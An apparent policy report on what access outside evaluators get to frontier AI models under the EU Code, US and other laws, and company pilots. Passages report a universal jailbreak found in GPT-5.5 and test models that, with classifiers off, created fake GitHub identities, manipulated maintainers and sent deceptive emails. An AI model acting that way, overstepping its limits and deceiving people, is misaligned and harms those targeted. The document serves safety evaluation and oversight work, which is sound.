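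The clause on the version without safeguards is ambiguous. Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", access to technical details such as activations and gradients, and then to the version with the fewest safeguards. If "as appropriate" covers the whole list, a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need the unprotected version. If it covers only the technical details, the unprotected version is part of the minimum. The stricter reading is more convincing, because the Code's commitment on access after release includes this version without the words "as appropriate". It would be odd to give evaluators less access before release, when their results can still affect it.

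Neither promise obliges a developer to train a helpful-only model, which the Code qualifies with "if it exists". Some version always has the fewest safeguards, but it might just be the ordinary weights with the classifiers off, so a developer could owe evaluators less by never making a helpful-only model. The elicitation rule limits this, because a developer who accepts that attackers might jailbreak the model can hardly match those attackers while the model still refuses requests. The wording about the fewest safeguards may also help an evaluator who suspects unlearning, because a copy from just before the unlearning has fewer safeguards than the finished model.

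The Code lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique, along with prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, rate limits and the computing power that a model uses while it answers. It doesn't include fine-tuning in the access that evaluators receive. An evaluator could still argue for it, because outside tests come under the same rules as the developer's own, and those rules require elicitation that matches the relevant attackers. If the risk scenario involves a thief who retrains the model, the tests would have to include retraining. But the developer can reply that its own staff have already done this, or offer the evaluator a copy that they have tuned, and the Code seems to allow that. An evaluator who wants to choose the training data therefore has to negotiate for that right.

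The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods, although Charnock and colleagues describe it in one place as a requirement. A developer may offer less time if it can explain why less is enough. It would be hard to justify giving only one week to an evaluator with a new agent test.

The rule on computing budgets is firmer because it requires, at a minimum, long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It sets no figure, but a developer who capped every hacking run at 2.5 million tokens would struggle to argue that the runs were long enough, because AISI found that models were still improving at 50 million.

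The promise to give evaluators access is "without prejudice" to a separate security rule, which requires signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who might get read or write access to the weights of an unreleased model. Evaluators who only send queries don't have such access. Those who edit activations might, and a developer could argue that fine-tuning amounts to writing to the weights, even if the evaluators never see them. It would be sensible to settle this before the testing period starts, because a background check could easily take several of the 20 days.

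### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

One exemption in the Code covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must know the earlier model well and must not foresee any materially different way for the new one to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, though the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

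If the quick benchmarks fail to elicit the new model's full capabilities, the model can be exempted from the outside test that would have revealed the mistake. The Code reduces this risk by requiring signatories to follow its elicitation rules for these benchmarks and leave a wide margin for uncertainty, but signatories still make the comparison themselves. The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper variant of an existing model. It couldn't plausibly have covered GPT-6 Astra, which broke into a simulated network that its predecessor had failed to break into on every attempt.

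The other exemption applies if a signatory looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The signatory then has to treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are few specialist evaluators, a developer could fail to appoint one despite an honest search. It could also fail because no evaluator would accept its terms, and the Code has no rule on what counts as a reasonable offer.

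The safety margin for each risk has to allow for under-elicitation, so a signatory that gives its evaluators poor access should need a wider margin. For example, a developer who gave evaluators three days and a model that refuses should need a wider margin than one who gave them a month and a helpful-only model. Whether that happens depends on how closely the Commission's AI Office, which receives the developers' reports, examines the access behind each result.

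### After release

The clearest promise to evaluators comes in Measure 3.5 of the Code, on monitoring models that are already on the market. Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists;
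- the chains of thought of both, where available.

"Free" presumably means free of charge. Developers can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They have to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and may set stricter criteria and admit fewer evaluators for the helpful-only model. A developer could let fifty groups test the product and two test the helpful-only model, and argue that both numbers were adequate.

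In other ways, evaluators get less after release than before it. Measure 3.5 has no equivalent of the 20 business days, the engineering support or the list of internals. The privacy rule is also weaker. Before release, signatories need permission to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs. Afterwards, they may access and analyse the results to assess and reduce the risk, and need permission only to train on the tests. Secret test questions are therefore better protected if evaluators use them before release.

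Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators from legal or technical retaliation, which would include closing their accounts. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

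### How the wording changed

The Code went through three drafts. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the first, in which signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. That passage contained no exemption like those added later. The drafters received strong feedback from both sides. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second.

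The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the duty to models that might add to the risks already on the market, and to risks that the developer lacked the expertise or information to assess. The drafters explained that developers feared having to get approval before release and thought there were too few evaluators, while other groups wanted mandatory outside testing.

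The second draft went further than the final Code on access in some ways. Its examples of good elicitation included using logits, switching off safeguards, and testing base models or helpful-only models. Signatories would "work towards" giving more evaluators grey-box and white-box access, after weighing the risks to security. For released models, they would offer "secure and non-restrictive access", with a suggested target of granting it within 30 days of a formal request.

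For the most severe risks, the draft also set a target for engineers to spend 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety. If that project took 20 engineer-years, the target would be 15.

Microsoft and Google, which both later signed the Code, objected to parts of these drafts in papers for the German government. In Germany's lobbying register, the Lobbyregister, the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) lists papers that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. The entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2024) lists one that Google Germany GmbH sent to the finance ministry in February.

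In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft argued that giving evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond the norms of the time, under which selected assessors followed strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred a choice of methods, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). It also thought setting a fixed share of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation.

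Microsoft was right about the hours, which measure effort rather than results. Its point about "non-restrictive" access is weaker, because the draft paired that term with rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. Bug bounties aren't a substitute for the disputed access, since participants usually test the product with its safeguards on.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes a more streamlined text, with 16 commitments on safety and security, down from 19 in the second draft. The final Code has 10. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to drop the emphasis on white-box and grey-box access. It pointed out that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that few people were qualified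 to do external testing.

Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) called compulsory third-party assessment contrary to the Act's risk-based approach and warned that it could create bottlenecks and expose trade secrets. It recommended "independent testing" instead, without explaining how that would differ.

The companies got some of the changes they wanted. The final Code no longer includes the words "non-restrictive", "grey-box" and "white-box", or the target for hours. But outside evaluation is still the default for a new frontier model, and evaluators still get computing budgets and engineering support. The final Code also states explicitly that access can include the version with the fewest safeguards, which the second draft had mentioned only as an elicitation technique. Overall, the final wording is better for evaluators than the complaints against the drafts might suggest.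 Other companies and civil society groups were also lobbying, so it is hard to know whose arguments influenced the final text.

### Three access levels

Under the Code's definition of "appropriate", a suitable method can come from best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues built a scale of access around these phrases, in which each level includes the access of the levels below it.

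| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, helpful-only version, classifiers off | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities | Sampling settings, test methods, share of dual-use training data | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
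| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Full internal test reports, transcripts, scaffold design | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

The scale gives negotiators a shared vocabulary, which the Code lacks, so an evaluator can ask for AL2 and mean something definite. The scale is more doubtful as an interpretation of the Code. Under the glossary, access is appropriate only if it is suitable and necessary for the assessment, and the three phrases describe ways to meet that standard. A developer therefore can't justify AL1 as best practice if the test requires more access.

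The Code defines "best practice" as the method developers accept as best at the time. If no developer lets outsiders fine-tune its models, fine-tuning access can't become best practice, however useful it is. "State of the art" avoids this problem because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

That difference matters because the rule requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. If Charnock and colleagues have placed fine-tuning correctly, a dangerous capability test of a new frontier model should usually start from AL2, and AL1 would be enough only if fine-tuning would add nothing. This is probably the best argument evaluators have for fine-tuning access under the Code, but it isn't conclusive because the developer could do the fine-tuning itself.

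### Who signed, and what the Commission can demand

PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns* (2025) lists Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of the Code. TechCentral.ie's *Google signs EU code of conduct for AI* adds Mistral and notes that Meta refused to sign. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that both companies had strong reservations. Google worried that the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the access rules.

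Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, as does any other company that sells such a model in the EU. But the Act is much less specific than the Code. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but doesn't require them to give outsiders access.

The Commission has stronger rights than evaluators. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If those don't settle whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase probably covers a helpful-only model or a fine-tuning interface, though the Act names neither. A company that refuses risks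 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This may give a private evaluator compulsory access if the Commission appoints it as an expert. Otherwise its position is weak. Signatories to the Code make their promises to the Commission, so an evaluator they turn away probably can't sue to enforce them. The Act gives companies that build products on a model a formal right to complain about its developer, but doesn't give evaluators that right. An evaluator can still write to the AI Office, though the Office may not act.

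*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, sets out the timetable. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office planned to spend a year working with developers, especially signatories, before full enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no published decision about the access evaluators should get. That isn't surprising after four months of full enforcement, since the Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. But it leaves "adequate" without an official interpretation, so developers and evaluators will have to keep arguing about what it means case by case.

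### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025), which sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

Under the standard, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make. Access to the product is enough for a report on refusals, but not for one on what the model can do. The standard therefore gives an evaluator grounds to decline a job, or to limit its conclusions, when the access doesn't fit the question. It binds only those who adopt it. Charnock and colleagues criticise both the standard and the EU Code for not explaining when each method of access is necessary.

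In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims, and its practices as well as its models, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system at the lowest to continuous checking at the highest, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

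These levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, while those of Charnock and colleagues measure what the evaluator can use. An audit can rank high on access but lower on confidence, because an evaluator with gradients and a fine-tuning interface may still have to trust the developer about which checkpoint it received. A company that wants to show a regulator how well its models have been tested would do best to report both.

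### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish how much outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

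SB 53 gives evaluators no right to any kind of access. A company could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders had done very little. But the law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised evaluators a helpful-only model and the company then withheld it, the state's attorney general could sue. Because the law can make voluntary promises enforceable, companies have some reason to keep them vague.

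The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to the subject. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could cause critical harm by modifying a model or running it with more computing power. Those two risks are among the main reasons to fine-tune a model and give it a large computing budget in tests, but the duty fell on developers and did not concern outside access. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it much more like California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

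The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy advanced models unless they took part. Companies would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the architecture on request, and those that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

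The bill would give one government department almost everything, including a copy of the weights, while private evaluators would get only what the department chose to arrange with them. This is the opposite of SB 53's weakness. With the weights, the department could fine-tune a model, choose its own sampling settings and use any scaffold. It would still have to train the refusals away itself unless it also asked for a helpful-only version.

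### Rules elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power responsible for identifying, assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, and requires them to report to the government. In Britain, AISI built its expertise without any regulation to enforce, as the lead drafters of the EU Code pointed out in 2025.

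China requires many AI services to undergo a security assessment before they open to the public. Its 2024 technical guidance tells developers to sample questions from a bank that the service should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of the sample. This tests safeguards, so a model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably would pass.

The EU Code names fine-tuning, raw outputs or other sampling controls, tools and a computing budget for tests, and a version without safeguards. For fine-tuning, it names only the method. The other six codes, laws and bills in the table name none of these. AEF-1 is in the last row but isn't counted here, because its access rule is general.

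| Instrument | Binding? | Version without safeguards | Fine-tuning | Sampling controls | Tools and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, before and after release | As a method, not as an evaluator's right | Logits and reasoning text, as appropriate | Yes, before release |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not named; the Commission could probably demand it | Not named; the same applies | Not named; the same applies | Not named |
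| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Not named; the government would get the weights | Not named; possible with the weights | Not named; possible with the weights | Not named |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes, with technical guidance | No | No | No | No |
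| AEF-1 | Only on those who adopt it | "Sufficient" access | "Sufficient" access | "Sufficient" access | "Sufficient" access |

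## What testers have actually been given

Almost no law specifies which version of a model a developer must give outside evaluators, so they have mostly received whatever each company chose to offer. Several companies now supply versions with few or no safeguards, but there appears to be no public case of a developer inviting a private evaluator to fine-tune a closed frontier model however the evaluator wanted.

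### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In early 2023 OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center check whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. According to the model's system card, the center's evaluation team worked with several early versions, could not fine-tune them, and never received the version that OpenAI released. The same team, which later became METR, tested Anthropic's Claude 2 a few months later, but then seems to have gone about a year without special access to a new model. METR and Apollo Research worked on GPT-4o in 2024 only after OpenAI had released it for text, according to the *GPT-4o system card*.

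Google let outside groups query a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. They could turn its safety filters down or off, but any trained refusals would have remained.

Records for 2025 are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the deepest access that any outside evaluator had before a model's release. Its questionnaire offered five levels:

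- the ordinary service with its filters on;
- the service with its filters off;
- a helpful-only or base model;
- a fine-tuning interface without safety screening;
- direct access to read and change the activations or weights.

For its o3 model, OpenAI ticked every level of access up to the helpful-only model and left fine-tuning and direct access blank. In a later record that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November, no company reported granting either.

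The table combines these records with Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its tests by model, and with accounts of AISI's tests. "Not stated" means only that these sources omit the detail, which a developer's system card may include.

| Model | Outside testers | Version supplied | Fine-tuning | Reasoning text | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Alignment Research Center | Several early versions, not the final one | No | No separate reasoning | Not stated |
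| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Unnamed groups | February checkpoint, filters adjustable | No | No separate reasoning | Several weeks |
| GPT-4o (2024) | METR, Apollo | Not stated; tested after the text release | Not stated | No separate reasoning | Not stated |
| o3 (April 2025) | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; helpful-only at most | No | Not stated | 2 to 3 weeks |
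| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed groups | Preview version, filters off | No | Not stated | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed groups | Helpful-only or base model | No | Not stated | More than 5 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nine, including CAISI, AISI, METR and SecureBio | With and without safeguards; helpful-only at most | No | Yes, for several testers | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI, Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated | Not stated | Less than a week |
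| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI, Apollo | Final checkpoint for Apollo | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | AISI | Cyber classifiers off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | AISI, Apollo | Cyber classifiers off for AISI; pre-release checkpoints for Apollo | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI, Apollo | Cyber safeguards off for AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

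None of these sources covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the table can't show whether access has changed with the newest models.

xAI's entry for Grok 4 looks the most generous but is the hardest to check, because xAI didn't name its testers. In the July questionnaire, xAI said it commissioned no outside tests before release. The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anyone can download and fine-tune Llama 4 and R1, but Qwen3-Max is closed.

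Since GPT-4, testers have been given better versions of models, but not consistently more time to test them. AISI received its snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the release, while Google's testers had spent several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro the year before. Query limits vary less than testing time. OpenAI, Google and xAI all reported capping testers' queries at a higher level than ordinary customers'.

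Access also depends heavily on the company. Of the 16 system-card entries on Apollo's list, 12 are for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic, one for Meta and none for Google. Apollo had a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give any formal assessment, so a tester named in a system card hasn't always reached a conclusion.

Several of the checkpoints Apollo tested were final or nearly final, so the tests came late in development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose the timing of outside tests relative to its own use of a model. OpenAI said outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

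### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI describes its arrangements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read its reasoning directly. Subject experts also used a helpful-only model to try their own biological scenarios, and rated how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert.

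By default, OpenAI gives testers models it intends for the public or for production. It gives deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it", which is sensible, but OpenAI decides when that is.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published contain a problem for anyone who tests a model without safeguards. Testers need written approval to publish results from a model that isn't public, and the definition of a model covers individual versions and snapshots. Once a model launches, evaluators can test the public version and publish what they find. But a helpful-only version normally never launches, so results from it would still need OpenAI's approval. (One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.)

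OpenAI has approved some detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5, but it keeps control longest over the results most relevant to a model's worst-case ability.

### Government agreements

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. It also said that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

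That is clear official confirmation that governments receive such models, but "frequently" could mean half the time or nearly always. The statement also doesn't specify which safeguards were missing or mention fine-tuning.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Britain's arrangements began less formally. Around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, press releases and news reports suggested that companies had promised the UK institute access to their models before release, but the summit's published text on safety testing contained no specific commitments.

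OpenAI gave AISI early versions of o3 to test for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities, along with an early version of the model's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber classifiers off, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Those tests and the later ones on Astra show that AISI can get a model's outer cyber safeguards switched off, but not that it regularly gets helpful-only models. It is also unclear whether developers have granted its request for a fine-tuning API.

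### The unpublished US framework and the White House Accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies met at the White House on 4 August to go over the draft. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

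Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the framework. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though her source said neither term was clearly defined. A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own staff may face limits on using it.

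Thirty days is slightly longer than the EU Code's example of 20 business days, but the thirty days are a maximum. Officials reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. The public accounts don't mention a safeguard-free version for capability tests, though CAISI might get one under its separate agreements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president in September to publish the framework's standards and operational details. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. Publication would also let private evaluators ask developers for the same versions the government receives.

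The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check only a company's internal controls and never run a model without safeguards.

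### What embedded evaluators can use

Embedded evaluators could get much more access than visiting testers do. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to give them access equal to that of "highly privileged employees", and specifies the systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. This would cover helpful-only models, fine-tuning and activations at any company whose own risk testers use them, though the letter doesn't name any of the three.

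Defining outside testers' access as equal to the staff's is a good way to write the rule, because it keeps up with changes in testing methods. But an outsider may not know what the staff can use and so can't tell whether the access is equal.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team works with company equipment and internal tools. Since Anthropic's own staff test helpful-only models, employee-like access could reasonably include those models. It is less clear whether METR may train a model or read its activations. METR's October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and answering that question doesn't require a model without refusals.

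Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access. In November the company announced a first phase, with four assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than he promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

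The table summarizes the public descriptions of each arrangement. Most of the details on OpenAI's assessors come from the company itself, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Version without safeguards | Fine-tuning | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear; employee-like access could include it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not named; selected training checkpoints | Not named | Not named |
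| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Not named; checkpoints from one training run | Not named; METR can design "elicitation experiments" | Not named |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not named; at least one internal-only model | Not named | Not named; raw reasoning text |

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is the only assessor whose published description clearly includes access to a model's internals. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, some of which may refuse fewer requests than the finished model. An "elicitation experiment" could equally mean fine-tuning a model or trying different prompts.

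Apollo's pilot gives six of its staff four months at OpenAI, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". By early December, those rules were already causing problems. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

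Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. More agreements should include this publication term, because it would fill in many of the "not stated" entries in records like the one above and make developers' refusals public.

The lack of a helpful-only model isn't a serious problem for most of these pilots. Apollo, METR and Transluce are mainly running propensity tests, studying whether models deceive people or work against their developers and whether monitors or evaluations catch it. OpenAI's first phase therefore adds little to outside tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

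### Government and private testers compared

Government testers don't always get a better version of a model than private testers do. OpenAI gave private groups GPT-5 without safeguards, and xAI says its outside testers had a helpful-only or base model. AISI, a government body, and Apollo, a private group, were equally short of time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Government evaluators seem to get more regular access than private ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to API queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. It cites tests by CAISI and AISI, and pilots involving METR and Apollo, as examples of deeper access. CAISI has standing agreements with several companies, while many private evaluators have to negotiate access for each model.

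Neither group has a clear public record of getting fine-tuning access. The nearest exception for private testers is the fine-tuning service Google once offered for Gemini 1.5, which an evaluator with an account could have used. But this was a product feature, not an arrangement for testing an unreleased model, and an evaluator would have had to start from the version with refusals.

OpenAI said it didn't ask outsiders to repeat its worst-case training of gpt-oss because the work needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Instead, assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results, including records of the model's attempts. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

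This review shows that outside reviewers can be valuable when they see a developer's methods, even if they don't run the training. But OpenAI's reason applies mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is much cheaper, and developers that sell fine-tuning already have most of the software for it. They could offer a named evaluator the same service without the data filter.

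### When access changed a finding or a safeguard

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 led to a change in the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. Such a jailbreak would have let ordinary users reach cyber abilities OpenAI meant to reserve for people it had vetted.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI couldn't properly test that final version. The public therefore has good evidence that the earlier safeguards were weak, but only OpenAI's account of how well the new ones work. Even a short second round of testing would have been more useful than another week with the old version.

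The July tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found behaviour that a test with less access might have missed. AISI had turned off the models' cyber classifiers and deliberately given them internet access. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and did not count them as 19 separate incidents.

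If the classifiers had been on, some of these actions might never have happened, and AISI would have learned less about what the models tend to do without them. The test strongly supports both disabling safeguards and building a simulated internet before doing so.

### Whether companies act on what testers find

Published responses like OpenAI's to the GPT-5.5 jailbreak seem uncommon. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings. Of these findings, it classed 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk.

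A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, since companies may fix problems quietly to avoid advertising a weakness, or for several reasons at once. The reports also include academic work, so the 86% figure isn't specific to evaluators with privileged access. One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, has long argued for stronger outside testing, but that doesn't undermine a count of public documents.

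The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Better access alone would not fix this, so access agreements should also require the developer to respond to each serious finding in writing and let the evaluator test the fix before release.
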